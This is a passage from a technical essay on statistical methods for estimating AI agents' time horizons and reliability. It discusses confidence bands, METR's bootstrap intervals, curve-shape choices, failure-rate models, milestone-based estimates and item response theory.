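| Equal to the horizon | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Half the horizon | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| A quarter of the horizon | 16 | 4.7 |

When all the tasks are shorter than the horizon, the evaluator has to extend the curve beyond the data, and the effect of any error in the slope grows with the distance. The uncertainty is also lopsided, which the formula doesn't show. Suppose the runs precisely establish an 86% success rate at 1.5 hours, and an estimated slope of 0.6 puts the horizon three doublings higher, at 12 hours. If the true slope is 0.8, the horizon is 7 hours, lower by a factor of 1.7. An equal error in the other direction, with a true slope of 0.4, makes the horizon 34 hours, higher by a factor of 2.8.

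### One length or the whole curve

An evaluator can also draw a confidence band around the curve. At each length, the standard error of the log-odds is √(1/W + (x − m)²/S). Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back to probabilities gives a *pointwise* band, which has a 95% chance of containing the true success rate at any one length chosen beforehand.

If the logistic shape is right, the true curve leaves the pointwise band at some length up to 15% of the time. A *simultaneous* band contains the entire curve 95% of the time. Two numbers, a level and a slope, determine a logistic curve, so the multiplier for this band comes from the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and is √5.99, or 2.45, instead of 1.96.

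The next table shows both bands for the 60 runs at 2, 8 and 32 hours.

| Task length | Estimated success | Pointwise band | Simultaneous band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 92% | 70% to 98% | 61% to 99% |
| 2 hours | 77% | 57% to 89% | 51% to 91% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 36% to 64% | 33% to 67% |
| 32 hours | 23% | 11% to 43% | 9% to 49% |
| 128 hours | 8% | 2% to 30% | 1% to 39% |

A firm that has already decided to delegate eight-hour jobs can use the pointwise band. A firm that uses the curve to find the longest job it can safely delegate should use the simultaneous band, because it chooses the length after seeing the results.

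At eight hours, the 20 runs alone would give a Wilson interval of 30% to 70%. Fitting the curve narrows this to 36% to 64% because it also uses the other 40 runs. The rows for 30 minutes and 128 hours have no runs, so their bands can be trusted only if the logistic assumption holds there.

When data are scarce, the pointwise band also gives a better interval for the horizon than the formula does. The interval contains every length at which the band includes 50%. For the 60 runs, it is 3.5 to 18 hours. That is a factor of 2.3 instead of the formula's 1.9, because the band allows for uncertainty in the slope. With 240 runs, the two methods agree. If the upper edge of the band never falls below 50%, the interval has no upper limit, and the evaluator can report only that the horizon is above some length.

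Public charts rarely include a band around the whole curve. METR plots each agent's fitted curve without one on its time-horizon page and gives an interval only for the horizon.

### METR's bootstrap

METR calculates its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap instead of the formula, because its runs are far from independent. Alexander Barry described the procedure in METR's March 2026 analysis of its modelling choices. It draws task families at random, with replacement, so some families appear several times and others not at all. Within each drawn family it draws tasks in the same way, and within each task it draws attempts. It then recalculates the family weights and fits a new curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the fitted horizons forms the interval.

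This shows how much the horizon might change with a different set of tasks from the same source. When METR (2026) discussed Claude Opus 4.5, the model's estimated horizon was about 4.8 hours, with a lower limit of 1 hour 49 minutes, and the note's author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

Most of the band's width comes from the choice of tasks. When METR moved to new evaluation software in January 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old software and the new. Each model's two horizons differed by at most a factor of about 1.5, and part of that difference probably came from the change of scaffold. The bootstrap intervals were wider, extending by a factor of about two or more in each direction.

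The formula helps show how little of a large evaluation helps estimate the horizon. GPT-5's horizon on METR's enlarged suite was 3.6 hours, with an interval from 2 to 8 hours. If its slope was 0.6, 41 independent runs on tasks as long as the horizon would give an interval of that width, while METR's usual evaluation has about 1,000 runs.

METR resamples tasks separately for each agent, so the intervals on its chart don't reflect that all the agents attempted the same tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* makes the common criticism that these intervals are too wide to separate models with obvious differences in ability, such as GPT-4, from March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024. But overlapping intervals don't show that two agents are equal, especially when both agents attempted the same tasks. METR says the errors on comparisons are "a bit smaller" than those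 on single horizons, though still too large to tell whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead. To compare two agents, an evaluator can draw one bootstrap sample of tasks, fit both agents' curves to it, record the ratio of their horizons and repeat.

### The shortage of long tasks

METR's own intervals follow the pattern in the table of suite lengths. The original suite had only 14 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. On that suite, Claude Opus 4.5's interval ran from 1.8 to 21 hours, with an upper limit 4.4 times the estimate. In January 2026, METR released an enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 31 such tasks. The interval narrowed to 2.8 to 12 hours, with an upper limit 2.3 times the estimate.

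The extra tasks narrowed the intervals less for weaker agents. GPT-5's interval covered a fourfold range on both suites, though its estimated horizon rose by 55%. The estimated horizons of the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs, and thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

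The improvement lasted only a few weeks, until METR added Claude Opus 4.6 in February. After METR corrected its fitting procedure in March, the model's estimated horizon was 12 hours, with the interval of 5 to 66 hours that Lee reported. Lee quotes METR's David Rein on the result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". The suite's longest tasks, at about 30 hours, were only 1.3 doublings above the estimate.

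A few tasks strongly influenced the estimate. When METR left out the 34 tasks that have public descriptions, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to a little over 7. Almost all of this drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on three of them, including one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are genuine and illustrate how noisy a horizon based on so few long tasks can be.

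shash42's *How to game the METR plot* warned about the same weakness in December 2025. It pointed out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell between one and four hours, the range where the best agents' horizons then lay. One or two more successes there would noticeably raise an agent's horizon, and a developer could get them, even unintentionally, by training on the right kinds of problem. One commenter replied that the case for exponential growth rests on six years of results and on similar trends in other data sets. That is a fair defence of the trend, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know one agent's horizon.

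On May 8, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of a stronger Anthropic model, to its chart, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. The longest tasks in the suite are less than twice that length. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus disputed that Mythos had "broken" the chart, arguing that the existing tasks left plenty of room to measure horizons at 80% or 95% success. The table of suite lengths partly supports him. When the longest tasks are as long as the 50% horizon, that horizon is uncertain by a factor of 3.4, but the 80% horizon by a factor of only 2.2. A 95% horizon is harder to measure because of the rare failures and broken tasks discussed earlier.

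METR agrees with its critics that the intervals are too wide. In January, it said it was working on adding longer tasks, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. But longer tasks are slow to make. The ones METR added in January already existed but had not been ready for the original suite, and had since passed METR's quality checks. METR also had times from people who completed the task for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, compared with 6 of the 14 longest in the earlier suite. It used estimates for the rest, because it had not asked anyone to try them, nobody had agreed to, or nobody had succeeded.

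The update by Kinniment and colleagues in November added far longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that puts the horizon of recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about a human work week. If that means 40 hours, a suite extending to four times the horizon needs tasks of 160 hours. At the $150 an hour METR assumed for a junior researcher, one human attempt at such a task costs $24,000, more than twice the illustrative price of a whole long task. Evaluators will therefore probably have to estimate how long most tasks of this size take people.

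### How the assumed shape moves the results

A bootstrap interval accounts for chance variation in which tasks were sampled and how the runs turned out, but not for possible errors in the curve's assumed shape, the fitting procedure or the task lengths.

METR found a mistake of this kind in its own code and corrected it on March 3, 2026. The code fitted each curve with a regularisation penalty that grew with the square of the slope, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, whose horizons lay near the end of the suite, a shallower curve crossed 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty had also generally made 80% horizons too short.

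The logistic shape causes a related problem. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents sometimes fail them. When the curve is fitted, a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts ten times as much as one on a task with a predicted rate of 50%. A few such failures therefore flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

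METR tested this by changing every result for Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This made the agent's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. An evaluator who sees a 50% horizon rise should therefore check whether the agent did better on long tasks or worse on easy ones.

METR then tried other curves on the same data. Some capped the success rate just below 100% or approached 100% more slowly. One, the Weibull curve, lets the risk of failure change as the task goes on. Others, such as a rolling average, assumed almost nothing about the shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most of the results stayed inside the bootstrap intervals, but more because the intervals are wide than because the curve is reliable.

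METR compared curves by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the agent's results on the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all agents predicted best. If the slope is known, the second term under the square root in the error formula disappears. The uncertainty then falls from a factor of 3.4 to 2.2 if the longest tasks are as long as the horizon, and from 6.1 to 2.5 if they are only half as long. A shared slope is therefore useful for a small evaluation, but the narrower interval is wrong if the new agent's slope differs from the others'. For example, METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon, and so a slope of about 0.4 instead of 0.6.

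Nguyen and Fithian kept the shared slope but estimated from the data how difficulty for an AI rises with human time. They found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises roughly in a straight line elsewhere. Moving an agent's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on unseen task families better than the shared-slope logistic did on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of those agents, the new horizon estimate fell outside METR's 95% interval.

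A horizon in a flat region of the curve is hard to measure as well as hard to interpret, because its standard error is inversely proportional to the slope. If the slope near the horizon were 0.15 instead of 0.6, and the 60 runs in the first example carried the same information, the factor of 1.9 would become about 13.

For the strongest agents, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly coincide with the logistic. This is reassuring for horizons of a few hours, but it isn't evidence about tasks longer than 30 hours, where the data end. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no prior reason to expect longer tasks to continue the straight line. Another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, could begin at 40 hours, and runs on shorter tasks couldn't reveal it.

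The largest dispute is over the 80% horizon. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), fitted a Bayesian model that gives each task its own difficulty, and concluded that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. METR's own alternative analyses changed them by at most a factor of two. Some of the disagreement can come from whether 80% means the average success rate over all tasks of a given length or the success rate on a typical one. Suppose the average curve has a slope of 0.6, and tasks near the 50% horizon have an intraclass correlation of 0.7. The average curve falls to 80% at a fifth of the 50% horizon. The curve for a typical task is about three times as steep, and falls to 80% at more than half the 50% horizon. A firm delegating a mixed batch of jobs needs the average curve.

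Moss also fitted four curve shapes to the growth of horizons over time. All four matched the existing data equally well but gave different forecasts. Such shapes are hard to tell apart partly because each agent's horizon is uncertain.

Task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest agents. To gauge the effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered its estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7.6, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

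*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its task lengths, raised horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas METR's correction for noise lowered them. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all the lengths in the same proportion cancels out of a growth rate. The error doesn't cancel out of the horizon itself, so it still matters to someone deciding whether to trust an agent with an eight-hour job.

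### Information per dollar

Using short tasks to locate a long horizon makes each run cheaper. The next table compares runs at different task lengths, with a 16-hour run as the unit. It assumes that the cost of a run is proportional to task length, with the illustrative $500 buying one run of a 16-hour task, and that the agent has a 16-hour horizon and a known slope of 0.6.

| Task length | Success rate | Cost of a run | Information per run | Information per dollar |
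|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 hours | 23% | $2,000 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 16 hours | 50% | $500 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 77% | $125 | 0.71 | 2.8 |
| 1 hour | 92% | $31 | 0.31 | 4.9 |
| 15 minutes | 97% | $8 | 0.10 | 6.6 |

By this measure, the shortest possible tasks are best at a slope of 0.6. Halving the length of a short task halves its cost but reduces its failure rate by only about 45%, so each dollar buys slightly more failures to learn from. The same is true for any slope below 0.69 per doubling of task length. With a steeper slope, the best length is an intermediate one. For a slope of 1, it is about 30% of the horizon, where the agent succeeds 85% of the time.

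With $10,000 for runs, an evaluator could make 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks and place the horizon within a factor of 2.8, or make 320 attempts at one-hour tasks and apparently place it within a factor of 1.6. But the second calculation assumes a slope of 0.6 between 1 and 16 hours, where the evaluator has no data. If the true slope is 0.4, the agent succeeds on 83% of the one-hour tasks, and the evaluator puts the horizon at about 6 hours instead of 16. The true horizon is then well outside the stated interval, and more one-hour runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

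Short tasks are also more sensitive to mistakes in the benchmark. If 1% of the 15-minute tasks are impossible, the success rate on them drops from 97.3% to 96.4%. With a slope of 0.6, this makes the horizon look about 30% shorter than it is. If 1% of the 16-hour tasks are impossible, the horizon looks only about 2% shorter. The apparent advantage of using short tasks therefore depends on nearly perfect scoring as well as on the shape of the curve.

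### Where to place the runs

If a decision depends on a single task length, the evaluator should test at that length and doesn't need a curve. To find a horizon, the evaluator can reasonably spend most of the budget on tasks within two doublings of the best guess, where an agent with a slope of 0.6 succeeds between 23% and 77% of the time. Some tasks have to be longer than the guess, ideally up to four times as long. These runs are the most expensive, but without failures on long tasks, the upper limit on the horizon depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

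When suitable tasks already exist, a good starting point is to make the number of runs at each length inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per run, a compromise like the one in the formula for the best number of repeats. For a horizon near 16 hours, that could mean 40 runs at 4 hours, 20 at 16 hours and 10 at 64 hours. At the prices in the table, these runs cost $35,000 and place the horizon within a factor of about 2.0. Twenty runs at each length cost $52,500 and place it within a factor of about 1.9.

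The first guess at the horizon may be wrong, so the evaluator should begin with a few runs at widely spaced lengths, such as 1, 4, 16 and 64 hours, and concentrate the rest at lengths where some runs succeed and others fail. If the horizon in this example turned out to be 64 hours, the 70 runs would place it only within a factor of about 3.6. Money for further runs would then be better spent on tasks longer than 64 hours than on more 4-hour tasks.

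A small share of the budget should still go to short tasks, to test the shape of the fitted curve. Nguyen and Fithian grouped tasks into bins, each covering a fourfold range of lengths, and compared the observed success rate in each bin with the curve. An evaluator can do the same, then refit the data with a shared slope and with a ceiling below 100%. If refitting moves the horizon outside its interval, the next runs should go to the lengths where the curves disagree. If no tasks exist at those lengths, the evaluator should report the horizon from each curve. If the horizon lies beyond the longest tasks, the evaluator should report only a lower limit.

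## Using shorter runs and partial progress in place of full long runs

At the illustrative prices, a 16-hour run costs $500 and a 160-hour run would cost about $5,000. To avoid paying for many such runs, an evaluator can extrapolate from short tasks, test a long task one stage at a time, or estimate reliability partly from other agents' results. Each method replaces runs with an assumption, and the evaluator needs some full-length runs to test that assumption.

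### The constant-failure-rate model

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed the simplest model of how success falls with task length. In it, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human time. Success then decays like a radioactive material. If t is the task length and h is the agent's half-life,

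success rate = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life is the 50% time horizon. Success drops to 25% at two half-lives and 12.5% at three, and doubling the length of any task squares the success rate. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate q:

horizon at q = h × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 0.15 of it, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it.

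A long task would behave this way if it were a chain of subtasks, the agent had to get every one right, and failures were independent. It wouldn't matter whether someone counted an hour of work as one subtask or six ten-minute ones. Ord suggested that a good fit would also be indirect evidence that agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes.

If the model were true, an evaluator would need to estimate only the failure rate. Suppose an agent fails λ times per hour and attempts tasks with a combined length of T hours. It fails λT times on average, and the count typically varies by √(λT), so the relative error of the estimated rate is about one over the square root of the number of failures. Ten failures give an error of 32%, and a hundred give 10%. Dividing the same hours into shorter or longer tasks makes little difference to the error.

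A budget of $10,000 buys either 20 runs of 16-hour tasks or 320 runs of one-hour tasks. If the agent's half-life is 16 hours, the long runs produce about 10 failures and the short runs about 14, for relative errors of 32% and 27%. The short runs are only slightly more informative per dollar, but they can all finish in a sixteenth of the time and can use existing tasks, whereas building 20 long tasks costs $200,000. Those 14 failures would also be enough to estimate the 99% horizon to within 27%. Without the model, showing a success rate above 99% at a single length takes 299 runs without a failure.

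### How well a constant rate fits

Ord's evidence came from METR's original results. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.25, and Ord considered the difference from the constant-rate prediction of 0.32 to be within the noise. The constant-rate model fitted human results less well. People succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord gives the model's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the correct figure is 0.4% and the mismatch is larger than it appears in the essay.

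Ord gave up the hypothesis in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, discusses a new analysis that fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, which can be written as

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

During a task, the failure rate stays constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every agent had a k below 1, usually around 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37.

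The next table compares three curves for an agent with a 16-hour horizon. The logistic curve uses the slope from the last section, 0.6 per doubling.

| | Constant rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 90% horizon | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes | 1.3 hours |
| 99% horizon | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Success on 64-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 23% |

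If the Weibull or logistic curve is right, assuming a constant failure rate overestimates an agent's success rate on short tasks and underestimates it on very long ones. The two curves fit METR's data about equally well, but Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth of the logistic curve's. An evaluator therefore can't determine the 99% horizon by choosing the curve with the best overall fit.

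A larger experiment seemed to show the opposite problem. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) concluded that reliability falls faster than a constant failure rate implies. It tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 completed runs.

Their averages don't support this. With the simpler scaffold, the models succeeded on 76.3% of short tasks, which take a person up to five minutes, and on 50.5% of long tasks, which take 30 to 120 minutes. Khanal and colleagues treat a long task as four times the length of a short one. At a constant failure rate, success on long tasks would be the fourth power of 0.763, or 34%. Taking the fourth power for each model separately and averaging the results is fairer and gives 46%, which is still below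 the observed 50.5%.

The argument for a faster decline rests on two models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 22% of long tasks, compared with a prediction of 33%. Mistral Nemo succeeded on 12% of medium tasks, compared with a prediction of 29% if those tasks are twice as long as the short ones. But under the study's length limits, every long task is at least six times as long as any short one. With a factor of six, the average prediction for long tasks falls to 36%, and all ten models do better than their individual predictions.

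Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed excess to clustered errors, because an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. But if the success rate of each step is fixed, clustering would increase the share of runs the agent finishes. For example, an agent that gets each of two steps right 90% of the time finishes 81% of runs if the failures are independent, and 90% if both steps always fail in the same runs.

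The time a task takes a person was also a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes could need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25. With partial credit, software scores fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more, but document scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A failure rate measured on one kind of work can therefore be badly wrong for another.

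### Why an average curve flattens

An agent's average success rate over easy and hard tasks can fall more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts, even if the failure rate is constant on every task. Suppose half the tasks of each length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 32 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 2 hours. On two-hour tasks, the agent succeeds 96% of the time on the easy half and 50% on the hard half, an average of 73%. Extrapolating from that average at a constant failure rate gives 28% on eight-hour tasks. The actual average is 45%, because the agent still completes 84% of the easy ones. The hard tasks cause most of the early decline, which slows once the agent fails nearly all of them.

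Ord noted this possibility in 2025, and it undermines the later conclusion that failure rates fall during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon could be an average over tasks with constant failure rates, or over tasks with rising ones. The fitted curves of 19 of the 20 models that Zhao examined in METR's newer data meet this condition, so more single runs could not show whether those models' failure rates fall during a task.

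Repeated runs can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If each task has its own constant failure rate, the chance of succeeding in both of two runs on a task of length t is the square of 2^(−t/h), or 2^(−2t/h). This is also the chance of succeeding in one run on an equally hard task of length 2t. The two chances remain equal when averaged over tasks if the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. An evaluator can therefore measure how often the agent succeeds in both runs at length t, then find the length at which it succeeds that often in a single run. If that length is more than 2t, failure rates fall during a task, and if it is less than 2t, they rise.

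For the ten strongest models in METR's newer data, Zhao's median estimate is about 1.4t. None of the intervals that Zhao counts as evidence shows a falling rate. In the older data, the intervals for the five strongest models all indicate a rising rate, even when Zhao compares only runs from different batches. The result is weaker in the newer data, where it disappears for tasks whose lengths come from timed human attempts. Zhao also points out that the apparent rise could mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human time. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the same task at several lengths.

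### Failures within a run

Researchers can directly control the number of steps in an artificial task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analysed 10,664 runs by nine models on four families of such tasks. In three families, the model had to track account balances, follow a changing variable or apply a series of edits to a text. In the fourth, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links with its own tool calls.

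A constant failure rate per step fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task family. But step accuracy in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, so the assumption of a constant rate could still be wrong. The next table shows what a constant rate would have predicted for the tool-using task. The published rates are consistent with 15 runs per entry.

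| Model | Observed at 8 steps | Predicted for 16 steps | Observed at 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 75% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 44% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 44% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 2% | 33% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the first row. The Wilson interval for 13 successes in 15 runs starts at 62%, whose square is 39%, and the interval for 2 successes in 15 ends at 38%. Qwen2.5-72B had also succeeded every time at two and four steps, so the shorter tests gave no sign of the collapse. Mittal cautions that reliability that looks comfortable at 8 steps can fall toward zero by 32, but testing on the tool-using task stopped at 16 steps because the budget ran out.

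Mittal's chains all pose the same kind of problem, so a group of easy tasks is less likely to keep the average up. This may be why success fell faster than a constant rate would predict for the strongest models on these chains, and more slowly on the mixed tasks of Khanal and colleagues. All nine models are far behind today's best, so the numbers matter less than the finding that assuming a constant rate can overestimate or underestimate success on long tasks.

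Projecting success on longer tasks from an average step reliability can be misleading. Mittal's study projects 42% success at 8 steps from an average step reliability of 61%, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. Averaging separate projections for each model and task could give a figure as high as 42% if some of them had nearly perfect step reliability.

Short runs can also end before a mistake causes a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that edits by an early GPT-4 coding agent eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The paper illustrates the effect of this dependence with a simple model in which, at each step, a run without a mistake has a 3% chance of acquiring one, and a run with an uncorrected mistake has a 5% chance of breaking down. After 100 steps, about 11% of runs are still going if the agent can't repair mistakes, compared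 with about 60% if it has a 25% chance of repairing a mistake at each step.

In the version without recovery, extrapolating from short runs can greatly overestimate how many runs last 100 steps. After 10 steps, 95% of runs are still going. Raising that share to the tenth power predicts that 57% will still be going after 100 steps, five times the true figure. Scoring that also catches hidden mistakes would pass only 74% of the 10-step runs. The tenth power of 74% is 5%, which is the correct share of runs that reach 100 steps without a mistake. An evaluator who extrapolates from short runs should therefore check the results more thoroughly than someone who will use them immediately.

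Models also differ in when they fail. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) asked models to play characters who had to wait 20 simulated minutes before eating something. GPT-4o-mini's failure rate was low and nearly flat. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite failed mostly in the first two or three minutes, while Llama-3.1-8B had one peak at the start and another after minute 14. This role-play is very different from professional work, but a test that stopped after five simulated minutes would have missed Llama's second peak.

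### Multiplying the success rates of stages

An evaluator can divide the long task itself into stages that end in milestones, instead of using different, shorter tasks. The evaluator prepares the state the work should be in at the start of each stage and runs the agent from there several times. The estimated success rate for the whole task is the product of the stage success rates.

For example, suppose a 16-hour task has four equal stages, and a run of one stage costs $125. The evaluator makes 20 runs of each stage, for $10,000 in total, and the agent succeeds in 16, 18, 15 and 17 of them. The estimate is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.85, or 46%. If p is the success rate of a stage and n is its number of runs, the error is approximately

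(relative error)² = sum over stages of (1 − p) / (np)

This gives a relative error of 21%, or 10 percentage points. Twenty full runs also cost $10,000 and have a standard error of 11 points, so using milestones barely improves the estimate.

Staged estimates are much more useful when success is rare. If the agent passes each stage 30% of the time, it completes the whole task 0.8% of the time, and 20 full runs would most likely all fail. The staged estimate has a standard error of 0.6 points. Matching that precision would take about 220 full runs and cost $110,000.

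The saving comes entirely from starting extra runs at later stages. Recording milestones in ordinary full runs doesn't improve the estimate of the success rate. If 20 runs start, 12 pass the first milestone and 9 of those finish, multiplying the success rates of the two stages gives 12/20 × 9/12 = 9/20, the same estimate as dividing finished runs by total runs.

Recording milestones helps diagnose why agents fail. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, found that in most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's apparent failures to reuse information from earlier in a task, the agent had never reached the point where it could obtain that information. The paper recommends reporting the final success rate and results at checkpoints.

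The product of the stage success rates is reliable only if the stages are the only route to success and a prepared start is as good as one the agent reaches by itself. An agent may do the stages in a different order, skip one or find another solution, and the product leaves out these successes. Højmark et al. (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared milestone estimates with full runs and found that the milestone estimates had lower variance but underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks.

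Højmark et al. found that a second method, expert best-of-N, underestimated the success rate more severely on every task. In this method, the agent proposes several actions at each step, a human expert picks the first one likely to make progress, and a formula lowers the estimated success rate to account for the help. The formula halves the estimate even for a step where the expert accepts the agent's first proposal, so ten trivial steps would reduce it about a thousandfold.

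Later work identified another source of error, a hidden factor that decides whether an entire attempt goes well. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. In their example, an agent understands a code base in 80% of its runs and then passes every stage, while in the other 20% it passes none. Tests from four prepared states would each have a pass rate of 80%. Multiplying those rates would give an estimate of 41% for full runs, but the agent finishes 80% of them.

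A prepared state may be cleaner than anything the agent would have produced, which makes the later stages look too easy. Replacing the agent's history with a short summary might instead make them look too hard. When Mittal shortened the history available to the models, success fell more steeply as the number of steps increased.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show that the conclusions milestone results support depend on whether a failure wipes out progress. Suppose an agent fails all ten runs at each of four milestones. If every failure sends it back to the start, we can conclude with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual milestones. If it keeps its progress after a failure, the same conclusion holds for only 10 attempts. Both results assume that the agent would do no better in real use than when started from the prepared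 states, an assumption the milestone tests can't check.

*Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark of scientific imaging software, tested agents separately on planning and on writing individual functions, then compared the results with their performance on complete tasks. When an agent had passed both tests, it completed the whole task in 5 of 7 cases, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely (the Wilson interval is 36% to 92%). Failing both tests did not rule out completing the task. Agents that had failed both still succeeded in 3 of 22 cases, because error messages and poor results during the full task helped them correct their mistakes.

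Partial credit is easier to collect because it needs no prepared states. Khanal and colleagues split each task into three to six weighted subtasks and scored each run by the total weight of the subtasks the agent completed. On tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, Qwen3 32B and Mistral Small both scored 0.67, but Qwen finished 62% of the runs and Mistral 53%. Partial credit can show that an agent is improving even if it never finishes a task, but a firm that needs finished work still needs to know the success rate.

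### Borrowing results from other agents

Results from other agents on the same tasks can show which tasks are hard before a new agent attempts them. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, puts agents and tasks on a shared scale:

log-odds of success = agent's ability − task's difficulty

If earlier results have already established the difficulties, the evaluator has to estimate only the new agent's ability.

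The potential saving is large. Suppose a big suite of tasks has an average success rate of 50% and an intraclass correlation of 0.7. Twenty runs on randomly chosen tasks estimate the average with a standard error of 11 points. If the scale were exact, 20 runs on tasks where the agent has a 50% chance of success would estimate its ability with a standard error of 0.45 on the log-odds scale. An error of that size moves the average for the whole suite by only 3.4 points, because most of the tasks are so easy or so hard for the agent that its chance of success on them barely changes. Those 20 runs, costing $10,000, would be as informative as about 220 runs on randomly chosen tasks.

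Real difficulty scales are not exact. In the study by Khanal and colleagues, GLM-4.5 Air completed 77% of the software tasks longer than 30 minutes and 50% of the web research tasks, while Llama 3.3 70B completed 12% and 68%. The order of difficulty is reversed, so no single ranking can describe both models. Even on METR's narrower set of tasks, ability and difficulty did not fully determine an agent's chance of success, so Nguyen and Fithian had to allow for extra agreement between the agent's repeated runs on the same task.

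A new agent is hardest to assess when it differs from the agents used to set the scale. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) divides an agent's ability into contributions from the language model and the scaffold. On coding benchmarks, this method predicted results for unseen combinations of the two almost as well as a version fitted to all the data. It is best suited to new pairings of language models and scaffolds that are already in the data, and has less relevant data to draw on when a language model has been trained in a new way.

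*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* tested how well a subset of tasks predicts results on a whole benchmark. It kept the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. Rankings of agents remained accurate, with rank correlations of at least 0.90 for the best selection methods. Predictions of the actual scores, which a reliability curve requires, were less dependable. They explained 90% of the variance when the test left out one agent at a time, but only 65% when it left out a whole scaffold and 54% when it left out a random fifth of the agents. For the web-browsing benchmark Online Mind2Web, predictions for an unseen scaffold were worse than guessing the average score every time.

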